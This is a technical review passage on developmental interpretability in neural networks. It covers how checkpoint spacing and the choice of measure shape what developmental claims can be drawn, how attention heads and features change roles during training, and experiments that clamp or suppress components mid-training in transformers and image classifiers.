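A gradual change looks like a jump if it fits between two checkpoints, as with the larger models of Olsson and colleagues. If Nanda and colleagues had saved checkpoints only at epochs 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000, the whole cleanup phase would have happened between the last two. The test loss would have been high at epoch 8,000 and low at epoch 16,000, and nobody could have told whether the drop took 100 epochs or nearly 8,000.

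In *Lagged Coupling*, a single-author preprint, Xun (2026) ran into this problem with real language models. Xun tested six Pythia models at eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. More than half of the training steps lie between the last two checkpoints. Instead of ablating the models, Xun steered them, training a linear probe to read a variable from the activations and then pushing the activations in the probe's direction to see whether the model's answer changed more than it did with random pushes.

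The probe worked almost perfectly from step 1,000 in every model. The pushes had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, so the step at which a probe can read a variable doesn't show when the model begins to use it. In four early cases the effect was harmful. The only clear positive effect came from the largest model at step 8,000, with nothing comparable at steps 4,000 and 16,000. It may have been a short-lived stage in the model's development, but Xun says the checkpoints are too far apart to tell. It may also have been chance, since 48 tests with this cut-off should produce about one false positive in that direction.

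Xun also reports that one public series of checkpoints for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was corrupted. Comparing digital fingerprints of the files revealed the corruption. Without such a check, a researcher could mistake a fault in the files for an event in training.

Closely spaced checkpoints are also hard to compare. *MaP* (2025) finds that benchmark scores rise and fall sharply from one checkpoint to the next, even late in training. Merging the weights of four to eight neighbouring checkpoints makes the scores much steadier. But with checkpoints 12.5 billion tokens apart, each merged model covers roughly 40 to 90 billion tokens, far more than the phase change that Olsson and colleagues observed, which lasted about 2.5 billion. Training also never passed through the merged weights, so a merged model is not an earlier stage of the final one.

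### The choice of measure

A measure can make steady progress look like a sudden jump, even when the checkpoints are close together. Suppose a model adds two five-digit numbers and has to get all six tokens of the answer right. If it gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right less than 2% of the time. At 90% per token, it gets the whole answer right 53% of the time.

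*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a long dispute on this point. Some researchers argue that the abilities that appear suddenly in larger models are a "mirage" created by measures such as accuracy, while others have found that the jumps persist with continuous measures. Much of this dispute is about models of different sizes, but the same question arises when comparing checkpoints from different points in training.

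Even among continuous measures, the choice of measure affects whether a change looks gradual or sudden. The two-weight network's loss has a plateau followed by a steep fall, but its output, plotted on a logarithmic scale, rises in an almost straight line until it approaches 1. Similarly, in the modular-addition run, the restricted loss started to fall thousands of epochs before the cleanup, but another of Nanda and colleagues' measures, which tracks how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies, rose slowly until the cleanup and then sharply.

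Averages can also hide abrupt changes. When Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on five-digit addition, with new examples at every step, each of the six answer tokens had its own phase change. The average loss showed only a series of small bumps, and one of the changes, at around step 270, was not visible because it overlapped with the end of another.

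## Components that were replaced, changed role or lost it during training

A progress measure based on the finished circuit can miss a component that did the same job earlier in training but later stopped doing it. Researchers have to analyse each checkpoint afresh to find such components.

### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the circuits behind four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks included indirect object identification and completing a date range with a later year. They repeated the search at each model's 154 public checkpoints, which cover 300 billion tokens of training. Their method uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters to the answer, then keeps the smallest set of connections that preserves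 at least 80% of the model's performance.

They also scored the heads in these circuits for known functions. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 began to act as a name mover, copying the correct name into the output, after about 4 billion tokens, and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence ("Friday" after "Thursday"), lost that function towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 took it on. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

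In the finished model, the name movers are four heads in layers 8 to 10. Head 6 in layer 4 still takes part in the task, but Tigges and colleagues list it as an induction head, which contributes to an earlier step. Ablating it in the finished model could show that it matters, but not that it once behaved as a name mover.

The algorithm changed much less than the heads. It has three steps. Induction heads and similar heads detect the repeated name, a second group passes this information on, and the name movers use it to attend to the other name. Some further heads make the repeated name less likely. For each step, Tigges and colleagues divided the damage from ablating the relevant heads by the damage from ablating every head that could affect that step. Once the circuit had formed, this share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer, with no dramatic shifts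 in any model.

The researchers identified the relevant heads again at each checkpoint, so the shares can stay level even as individual heads join or leave the circuit. The final circuit is therefore a good guide to how earlier checkpoints did this task, but a less reliable guide to which heads did it. The measurements also start only once every type of head is present, so they don't show how the circuit formed. They cover one fairly simple task in one family of models.

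Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help to keep performance stable, but they leave the exact mechanism open. A small calculation shows that a job can move from one head to another without any visible drop. Suppose again that two heads supply the same information with strengths u and v, and that later layers need the total to be 1. At first u = 1 and v = 0. But the first head could be slightly more useful elsewhere if it dropped this job, which adds 0.01u² to the loss:

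(1 − u − v)²/2 + 0.01u²

Under gradient flow, u starts to shrink, the total falls slightly short of 1, and the shortfall makes v grow. After that, u halves about every 70 units of time, and the shortfall never exceeds 1%. In the end u is 0 and v is 1. Ablating the first head now has no effect, although that head once supplied the whole total.

### Function-vector heads that once looked like induction heads

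A head can also stay useful to an ability while changing how it contributes. In a few-shot task, the prompt gives several worked examples and then a new question. Some heads, called function-vector heads, carry a compact summary of the task the examples illustrate. To find them, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows the task, then replace one head's output with its average output on correct examples. The head's function-vector score is how much this replacement raises the probability of the right answer.

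*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Ablating induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did. But the two kinds of head resemble each other. In most models, the top function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95% of all heads, and the top induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores.

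They therefore repeated the ablations for each kind of head, leaving the top 2% of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

This result is compatible with that of Olsson and colleagues, who measured in-context learning by how much the loss falls over the course of a text. Yin and Steinhardt found that, by that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank in larger models. The two measures capture different abilities, though researchers call both in-context learning.

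They then examined seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints each. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared. So the function-vector mechanism, which matters most to few-shot accuracy in the finished models, probably didn't start the improvement.

Many of the heads that became function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were as high as those of the heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

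Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. The first is that the model learns induction, which is simpler, then builds the function-vector mechanism from it and drops induction where the new mechanism works better. This fits the one-way change and the later arrival of function-vector heads, but some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training.

The second possibility is that these heads combine induction with another mechanism. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention is divided between the two, even though they still perform induction. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does a lot of harm. If the ability depended on the combination, removing those heads should do less harm.

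The order of events doesn't establish either explanation, since induction may simply be easier to learn. Ablating the finished models doesn't settle the question either. Yin and Steinhardt treat the small effect of removing pure induction heads as evidence for the stepping-stone idea, but the effect would be just as small if induction had never contributed to the function-vector mechanism. They suggest testing the idea by removing induction heads during training.

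### In-context learning that fades

Sometimes a model loses an entire ability during training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by another image to classify. Three of the eight always belonged to the same class as the image to classify, so the model could copy the label from the context. But each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels instead.

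The researchers tested which method the model was using by replacing the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each sequence. Memorised labels are useless in this test, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. The model's accuracy rose well above that level and then declined, even though the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

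Neither ablating the final model nor looking at the loss curve can reveal the lost ability, since both methods can solve the training task.

Weight decay helps remove the memorised solution in grokking, so Singh and colleagues tested whether a similar penalty on large weights would preserve in-context learning. Moderate penalties preserved it for as long as they trained the models. They infer that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

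In-context learning faded at every depth they tested, though more slowly with more classes. They used two random seeds per setting and didn't train large language models. Natural language has a few common words and many rare ones, and a moderate imbalance of this kind also delayed the fading in their experiments. They suggest this may be why nobody had yet reported it in language models.

### Two strategies that share parts

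Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline of in-context learning in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, which was small enough to analyse in detail. Each sequence had only two labelled images before the query. A hybrid strategy replaced in-context learning. The network learns which label belongs to each class, and heads in the second layer attend to that label in the context and copy it. This works even when the label is next to the wrong image, but if the label is missing from the context, the network does barely better than chance.

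To locate the change, Singh and colleagues combined parts of different checkpoints from the same run. When they put the final checkpoint's second layer into earlier checkpoints, those checkpoints behaved much as before, including the ones that relied on in-context learning. The exception was the initial plateau, before the second layer had formed. When they put the first layer from one checkpoint into later ones, the later checkpoints behaved like the earlier one.

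The switch therefore happened in the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token began to attend to the current token. The induction heads in the second layer kept performing almost the same computation, but as part of a different strategy.

Ablating the finished network gives an incomplete picture of this. If the second-layer heads lose the first layer's contribution to the information they copy, accuracy falls from 98.7% to 59.3%. If they lose its contribution to the information they use to find the right position, accuracy falls to 57.5%. The finished network therefore depends on its first layer, but a one-layer transformer can also learn the hybrid strategy, so the strategy itself doesn't require two layers. Singh and colleagues attribute this dependence to the parts that the hybrid shares with in-context learning.

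They also tested whether those shared parts help in-context learning to form. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network plateaued for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the final second layer from the original run and kept that layer fixed. That layer might have kept traces of the original run's in-context learning, so they trained another network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve. Second layers taken from this run after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences also let a new network develop in-context learning, but earlier and later ones did not.

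So a partly formed hybrid strategy can supply parts for in-context learning. The network trained on hybrid-only data also learned the hybrid strategy without first going through in-context learning. In-context learning was therefore a real stage of the original run, but the hybrid strategy can form without it.

Singh and colleagues capture these interactions in a model with four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d. In-context learning uses a, b and c, and the hybrid strategy uses d, b and c. If E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the two strategies, the loss is

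(E₁ + μ)E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

The constant μ favours the hybrid strategy in the long run, because the first term reaches zero only when E₂ does. The last term penalises the network for keeping both a and d. In the simulation, d has 160 numbers and the other lists have 20 each, so d is slower to learn. At first a, b and c grow together, and in-context learning appears. Then d grows and a returns to zero.

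The final value of a is the same as if the network had never learned it, and setting a to zero changes nothing. But b and c, which the hybrid strategy now uses, first developed together with a.

The model also predicts that in-context learning will last if μ = 0, which means it can do the task as well as the hybrid strategy. To bring a real transformer closer to this case, Singh and colleagues made the matching image in the context identical to the query, and in-context learning persisted.

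### Neurons that matter more at the start

The neurons in image classifiers that Biderman and colleagues use as a cautionary example respond mainly to one class of image. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured this selectivity as

(m − r)/(m + r)

where m is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and r its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 6 for its favourite class and 2 for the rest scores 0.5.

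In ResNet-50, an image classifier with four successive groups of layers, average selectivity rose sharply in all four groups during the first epoch of training. It then fell within a few epochs in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

At different epochs, the researchers set neurons to zero in one group at a time, starting with the most selective. This did more damage early in training than later in the first and third groups, especially the third. The trend was less clear in the second group. Throughout training, removing selective neurons from the last group, which directly supports the classification, did more damage than removing random ones.

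In the first three groups, selective neurons mattered more early in training than they did later, but at every epoch removing them did less damage than removing random neurons. Selectivity also changes during training, so the most selective neurons at one epoch may not be the most selective at another.

Leavitt and Morcos studied selectivity in 2020 by adding a term to the loss that penalized it. According to Ranadive and colleagues, this and related work showed that networks can lose much of their selectivity with little drop in accuracy, and sometimes become more accurate. Selectivity can therefore be harmful, so it is puzzling that networks develop it.

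Leavitt and Morcos mostly applied the penalty throughout training. Ranadive and colleagues used the same penalty on the first three groups but varied when it began. A strong penalty lowered accuracy when it was applied from the start, but made little difference when it was applied from the second epoch onwards. A weak penalty did little harm even from the start. These results are compatible with those of Leavitt and Morcos. A network can do without much of its selectivity, but suppressing it strongly in the first epoch interferes with learning.

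This is better evidence about development than the ablations are, because the penalty changes how the network learns. But it doesn't show that the network needs early selectivity. When Ranadive and colleagues switched the strong penalty off after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20. Forcing selectivity above its usual level also did harm, so some of the damage may come simply from disturbing the first epoch.

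Ranadive and colleagues don't know how early selectivity helps. They speculate that the network behaves almost linearly at first, so later layers can make crude decisions using class information from earlier ones. They support this with their finding that early and late layers' representations of images were much more similar to each other in the first few epochs than afterwards.

### Following features instead of heads

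An attention head stays in the same place in the network even if its role changes, so researchers can track it throughout training. A feature is harder to track because it is a direction in activation space, and that direction can rotate during training. Two recent methods instead identify a feature by the inputs that activate it.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that takes activations from several checkpoints as input. For each token, it computes one shared set of feature activations and uses them to reconstruct each checkpoint's activations, with a separate vector for every feature at every checkpoint. The vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint, and training the crosscoder pushes the length towards zero where the feature is absent.

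They applied this to one middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, at 32 checkpoints each. Some features already exist in the random starting weights and gradually fade. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000, and most of these then persist for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Features also change direction around step 1,000, so much that the new direction is nearly at right angles to the old one.

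In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues consider this order consistent with induction's dependence on previous-token information. The induction heads that Yin and Steinhardt observed appeared much earlier than these induction features, so the date of induction depends on whether one tracks heads or features.

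They also found that some features replaced others. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", the smaller model has to ignore the singular "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the phrase between subject and verb or the end of that phrase. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different points in training. At each checkpoint, ablating a few dozen of the top features was enough to disrupt the task.

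*Features have life history. And we should care* trains a separate sparse autoencoder at each of seven checkpoints, then matches the features. It compares their activations on the same 20,000 tokens, pairs the features one to one to maximize total similarity, and accepts only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. A feature could in principle drift far through a chain of such matches. If it correlates at 0.5 with its successor, which correlates at 0.5 with the next, the correlation between the first and third could be as low as −0.5.

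Neither method is suited to recording a change of role like the one Yin and Steinhardt saw in heads. If a feature began to respond to entirely different inputs, both methods would tend to count this as one feature disappearing and another appearing.

The matching identified about 50 persistent features in each of two Pythia models. To test their importance, the study removed all of them at once and measured how much the loss rose, then did the same with similar numbers of other features. The table gives the increases in loss in nats, with 95% confidence intervals.

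| Features removed together | 160 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Features at the same level of the hierarchy, without a stable history | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Features at the bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the larger model, the persistent features clearly matter more than the others. In the smaller one, the intervals in the first two rows overlap considerably, so it's uncertain whether the persistent features matter more. Almost all of the damage in the smaller model also comes from features that are hard to interpret, many of which respond to fragments of characters. Removing only the persistent features with clear meanings raised the loss by just 0.001 nats. The study calls its evidence correlational and doesn't claim to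 show what causes the persistent features to form.

Most of these features already respond to much the same tokens at step 1,000 as at the end of training, but their directions are still far from final. Replacing the persistent features' directions in the finished models with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, about as much as removing the features did. Some of this increase may simply reflect the general rotation that Ge and colleagues observed, since later layers would no longer be tuned to the old directions. Even so, the features' importance in the finished models depends heavily on changes that came after the tokens they respond to were largely fixed.

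## Removing or supplying components during training

The most direct test of developmental necessity is to carry out the altered training run that the claim describes, as Yin and Steinhardt suggested doing for induction heads and function-vector heads. The experimenter trains the network twice, from the same starting weights and on the same examples in the same order, and interferes with a component in only one of the runs. There are three ways to do this:

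- Remove the component from the start and keep it out. If the later circuit or ability still forms, it does not need the component under these training conditions.
- Suppress the component for part of the run and then release it. Varying the moment of release shows whether the component has to be present at a particular time.
- Supply the component ready-made from the start. If the rest of the circuit then forms sooner, having to learn that component was slowing the network down.

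Removing a component is more informative when the network still learns the ability than when it doesn't. A minimal network that never has a previous-token head can't complete A B C A B, but this failure doesn't show that the head influenced how the induction head developed, because the finished circuit uses both heads. To show that a component matters for learning in particular, the experimenter has to restore it later or choose one that the finished ability no longer uses.

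### Training with a single head

Singh and colleagues based their method on optogenetics, a neuroscience technique that uses light to control selected nerve cells. Their software can replace any activation with a chosen value on every forward pass during training, and gradient descent then adjusts the other weights with the replacement in place.

One experiment tested whether a network needed Head 3, the strongest of its eight second-layer heads, or needed several heads at all. It trained eight new networks from the same starting weights, each with a different second-layer head active and the other seven silenced throughout. All eight networks learned the training task almost perfectly, but they went through the phase change later than the full network. Since seven of them never had a working Head 3, that head is not developmentally necessary in this setting. The extra heads make learning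 faster but are not required.

An extension of the two-weight network shows how this can happen. Suppose two heads add their outputs, for a total of a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and the correct total is 1. The first head's weights both start at 0.02 and the second head's at 0.01.

| Heads that can learn | Time until the total reaches 0.5 | Final output of the first head | Final output of the second head |
|---|---|---|---|
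| Both | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| First only | 3.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 4.6 | 0 | 1 |

When both heads learn, their outputs grow at the same proportional rate, so the first head's output stays four times as large as the second's. Ablating the first head in the finished network would cut the total from 1 to 0.2. But a network trained without that head still learns the task completely, because the second head grows until it supplies the whole total. Successful training without the first head therefore doesn't show that it contributed nothing in the ordinary run.

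Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads race to reduce the loss. Head 3 is consistent with this, because it also learned fastest when trained alone. Across five sets of starting weights, heads that learned quickly on their own mostly became strong in the full network, though the correlation was weaker than for other measures of a head's strength.

The race doesn't fully explain the order in which the heads emerge. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest on its own, so Head 3's presence may have helped it. In the example above, the order could never change in this way because the heads influence each other only through the shared error. Singh and colleagues considered whether later heads learn to correct the mistakes that Head 3 leaves, but they found mixed evidence and left the question open. Head 3 alone gets 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong,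 and these seem to be harder for the other heads too, which counts against the idea. But Head 3 also copies two of the five labels less reliably than the other three, and Heads 1 and 5 almost never make mistakes on those two when given perfect attention patterns, which supports it.

A milder form of removal leaves a component in place but stops it from learning. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) studies how the induction mechanism emerges in a two-layer transformer whose embeddings and value matrices stay at their random starting values. Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens, and value matrices help determine what a head copies. This tests whether those parts have to learn, not whether the network needs them. Even random embeddings give each token its own vector, so later parts can tell the tokens apart.

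### Why three factors make a long plateau

Supplying a component answers a different question, and Singh and colleagues used a small mathematical model to explain what to look for. They extended a model that Jermyn and Shlegeris had published in 2022, in which the loss has a plateau for the same reason as in the two-weight network: the output is a product of learned components. The extended version has three lists of numbers, a, b and c, and the loss is

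½ Σ (aᵢ\*bⱼ\*cₖ\* − aᵢbⱼcₖ)²

where the sum covers every combination of entries and the stars mark the target values. Clamping a list means holding it at its target throughout training.

One number per list is enough to show the effect. If each target is 1, the rate of change for a is

a′ = bc(1 − abc)

and the rates for b and c have the same form. The table gives the result when every number that isn't clamped starts at 0.01.

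| Clamped at 1 throughout training | Left to learn | Time until the output reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a, b and c | 99 |
| c | a and b | 4.6 |
| b and c | a | 0.7 |

With nothing clamped, a starts to grow at a rate of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The loss stays above 81% of its starting value for about 98 units of time, then falls to 1% within the next 2. Clamping c gives the two-weight network, which has a much shorter plateau. Clamping b as well leaves only a to train, and it follows an exponential curve with no plateau.

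Experimenters may be able to find the interacting parts of a circuit by clamping more and more of it during training until the rest learns smoothly. If learning still plateaus, at least two parts are probably still interacting.

Clamping a or b instead of c would shorten the wait by exactly as much, because the three numbers play the same role. A result like "supplying this part makes the circuit form 20 times sooner" can therefore be true of every part at once, so the speed-up alone does not identify a single bottleneck.

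### Clamping parts of the induction circuit

Singh and colleagues applied this procedure to the network that has only Head 3 in its second layer. They supplied different parts of the induction circuit and trained the rest from scratch.

| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
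| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Phase change with a similar shape |
| All of layer 1's contribution | Matching and copying | Sharper phase change, about 75,000 iterations |
| Correct matching | Copying | Smooth and exponential |
| Correct copying | Layer 1 and matching | Short plateau, then a phase change of about 50,000 iterations |
| Layer 1 and copying | Matching | Closer to exponential |

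("Iterations" is the paper's word. The numbers probably count training sequences, since a whole run sees about a million of them, 32 at a time.)

They infer that three subcircuits interact to produce the phase change:

- Layer 1 attends to the previous token and copies information about it forward.
- Matching lets the second-layer head find the position whose mark agrees with the query.
- Copying passes the label at that position to the output.

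A network that copies weakly gets little benefit from better matching, so weak copying slows the development of the other parts. Earlier work had mostly concentrated on previous-token attention and matching, and treated copying as easy. Muşat and colleagues later derived the division into these three parts mathematically for their simplified transformer, where γ, β and α stand for copying, matching and previous-token attention.

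The evidence is strongest for copying, whose curve is clearly exponential. It is weaker for layer 1 because no clamp leaves layer 1 as the only part to learn. Layer 1 is inferred to form a single smooth part from how the other curves change when it is supplied.

Singh and colleagues also used this division to study why the phase change comes later when there are more character classes or more labels, which the ordinary loss curves don't explain. When they supplied two subcircuits and left the network to learn the third, adding classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding labels did the reverse. Supplying only layer 1 could not separate the two effects, because the combination of matching and copying was learned more slowly in both cases. The pattern held for most starting weights, although in some ordinary runs the network learned with 15 labels as quickly as with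 10. They suggest that a large vocabulary might similarly delay induction heads in language models, but they didn't train any language models.

### Why a finished layer is a poor clamp

Singh and colleagues supplied layer 1 by copying its weights from a finished network and freezing them. They used three donor networks, trained from random seeds 5, 6 and 7. All three had learned induction circuits, and each had several previous-token heads. The recipient's second layer always started from seed 5. It learned much faster with the first layer from the seed-5 donor than with either of the others, although all three donors already performed the layer's task.

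The difference comes from the direction in which the first layer writes its information into the activation space shared by all layers. The previous-token mark works equally well in many directions, as long as the second layer learns to read the right one. If the second layer's random starting weights respond ten times as strongly to one direction as to another, a donor that writes in the first direction gives the second layer a head start. The seed-5 donor had trained with a second layer that started from exactly the same weights as the recipient's, so it had probably learned to write in a direction to which those weights already responded slightly.

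A transplant therefore tests the value of a finished first layer together with the fit between donor and recipient. An experimenter who used only the seed-5 donor would overestimate how much the missing layer had delayed learning, and one who used only the other donors might underestimate it.

Researchers can supply a component by clamping activations, without choosing a donor. Singh and colleagues supplied matching by fixing Head 3's attention at 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else. They supplied copying by using the head's attention scores for the two labels as the output scores for those labels.

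Supplying layer 1 took two passes through the network. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, where the letters are characters and the digits are their labels, the second layer received A A 0 B A in the first pass. Each of the three middle positions then carried the item before it, as it would with a perfect previous-token head. The software recorded where the second layer attended. In the second pass, the second layer received the original sequence and copied from it using the recorded attention.

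This makes the task slightly easier than usual, because in an ordinary network each position holds both its own item and the mark from its neighbour, and the second layer has to separate them. The researchers accept this because a phase change that still occurs with this help is good evidence that interacting parts remain.

### Supplying a part removes the need to learn it

When matching is supplied, nothing in training pushes Head 3 to learn it, just as a and b had nothing to learn when the two-weight network already had a complete solution. A clamped run can show how the remaining parts learn, but not how the clamped part would have developed alongside them.

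Some safety researchers use this effect deliberately. Barez and colleagues describe 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to character traits such as flattery or malice. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on new data, can accidentally strengthen such a trait. Adding the trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning limits how much of the trait the model acquires, probably because training no longer has to change the weights to produce a direction that is already there. In studies of how circuits form, a component may likewise be missing at the end of a run because the experimenter supplied it during training, even though the model would readily have learned it otherwise.

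### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues supplied part of the induction circuit by changing the architecture. To decide where to attend, a head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can attend to. In an ordinary one-layer transformer, a position's key depends only on the token there, which rules out induction. Their smeared keys mix in the key from the position before:

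new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

The share s lies between 0 and 1, and each head learns its own value.

In the earlier sequence A B C A B, if a head has learned s = 0.1, its key at C is one tenth C and nine tenths B. If the query from the final B responds only to B, the position of C scores 0.9 and the two positions of B score 0.1 each, because their keys are nine tenths A. The head attends to C and can copy it, so it can perform induction without a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

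If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, smeared keys should produce the phase change even in one-layer models, and perhaps make it happen earlier in deeper ones. If induction heads are only one of several important mechanisms, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the first prediction. One-layer models, which otherwise never develop in-context learning, did so with smeared keys, and models with two or more layers developed it sooner.

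The smeared-key experiment addresses one alternative explanation for the original coincidence, that both changes followed from the model learning to pass information between layers. A one-layer model has no second attention layer to pass information to, so this can't explain its improvement. But smeared keys make it easier to use information about neighbouring pairs of tokens for any purpose, and induction is only one such use. The experiment shows that this information was a limiting factor, but doesn't prove that all of the improvement came through induction heads.

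Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but say that larger models may also use other mechanisms or switch to a different one later in training. The function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied may be an example of such a switch.

Giving one first-layer head perfect previous-token attention had little effect on the phase change in the network of Singh and colleagues. This clamp supplied much less than smeared keys do, so the two results need not conflict. With the clamp, the head still had to learn to copy what it attended to, and the second layer still had to learn where to read the copied information. Smeared keys put the previous token's information directly into the key, where a head can use it at once. A report on whether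 supplying previous-token information helped therefore needs to specify how much of the path the experimenter supplied.

### Suppressing syntactic attention

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind on how language models handle grammar. It trained BERT-type models, which learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Some attention heads in these models specialise in grammatical relations. One may attend from a noun to its adjective, and another from a verb to its object. The paper calls this syntactic attention structure. Earlier experiments tested only whether such heads are necessary in a finished model, and found that pruning them does more damage than pruning other heads.

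In ordinary training, syntactic attention (attention between grammatically linked words) appears abruptly during a steep fall in the loss that begins after about 20,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model improves sharply on BLiMP, which tests whether it scores the grammatical sentence in a pair higher than the ungrammatical one. To test whether this improvement depends on syntactic attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises or rewards such attention, depending on the term's sign. Unlike a clamp, the term does not fix the attention pattern.

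The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three random seeds. Each model received further training for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
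| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training removed the sudden improvement in grammar and left the model less accurate. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for these abilities to develop, and that suppressing it "prevents" complex grammatical abilities. "Prevents" seems too strong for the average score, because the suppressed model keeps about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing, which would score 0.50. Barez and colleagues describe the same result as a delay, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the abilities.

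It is also hard to conclude from this result that the model needed syntactic attention to learn grammar, because the suppressed model still lacks that attention at the end of training. Its lower score might mean that good grammar depends on this attention in the trained model, whether or not the attention contributed to learning. The penalty also restricts more than a few specialised heads. A transformer uses attention to move information between words, so penalising attention between linked words makes it harder for the model to use the words that matter most to its predictions. Penalising attention between unrelated words at similar distances would help to show how much of the damage comes from the restriction itself.

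Promoting syntactic attention lowered the loss early in training, but by 100,000 steps the model had the worst loss and GLUE score of the four, and its grammar was no better than usual. The break in BLiMP came after syntactic attention began to rise but before it levelled off. Chen and colleagues take this to suggest that the model needs only a certain amount of it. Such a threshold would also fit their finding that, among ordinary runs with different seeds, more syntactic attention did not correlate with better abilities.

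#### Brief suppression

Suppression also helped early in training. The suppressed model's loss started to fall sharply at around 6,000 steps, well before syntactic attention would normally appear. Chen and colleagues infer that the model was learning an alternative strategy that syntactic attention ordinarily inhibits. They then varied how long the suppression lasted.

Models released after 3,000 steps developed more syntactic attention than ordinary models, and developed it sooner. After 100,000 steps, their loss was slightly but significantly lower, but their GLUE and BLiMP scores were not significantly different. The loss advantage was no longer significant in longer runs. So temporarily removing this component did no lasting harm and may have helped a little.

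The longer Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, the less it rose afterwards. After long enough suppression it did not rise at all, even though the model was then free to develop it. The image classifiers of Ranadive and colleagues, by contrast, caught up once the penalty ended. Chen and colleagues interpret the lasting effect in their model as the end of a critical learning period, a stretch of training outside which a model cannot acquire certain patterns. They analysed checkpoints only up to 300,000 steps, so the model might still recover much later.

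Models released at around 6,000 steps, in the middle of the transition to the alternative strategy, performed worst, even compared with those released later. If the damage came only from time spent without syntactic attention, later release should have been at least as harmful, so some of the damage must come from changing the loss at a sensitive moment. An experimenter who had tested only a release at 6,000 steps might have attributed all the damage to the missing syntactic attention.

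### Damage from the intervention itself

In the clamping experiments, giving a single first-layer head perfect previous-token attention had little effect, but forcing the same pattern on all eight heads slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some first-layer heads normally help with copying and could no longer do so, so the clamp probably removed one part of the circuit unintentionally while supplying another. Someone who saw only the eight-head run might wrongly conclude that previous-token attention hinders the induction circuit.

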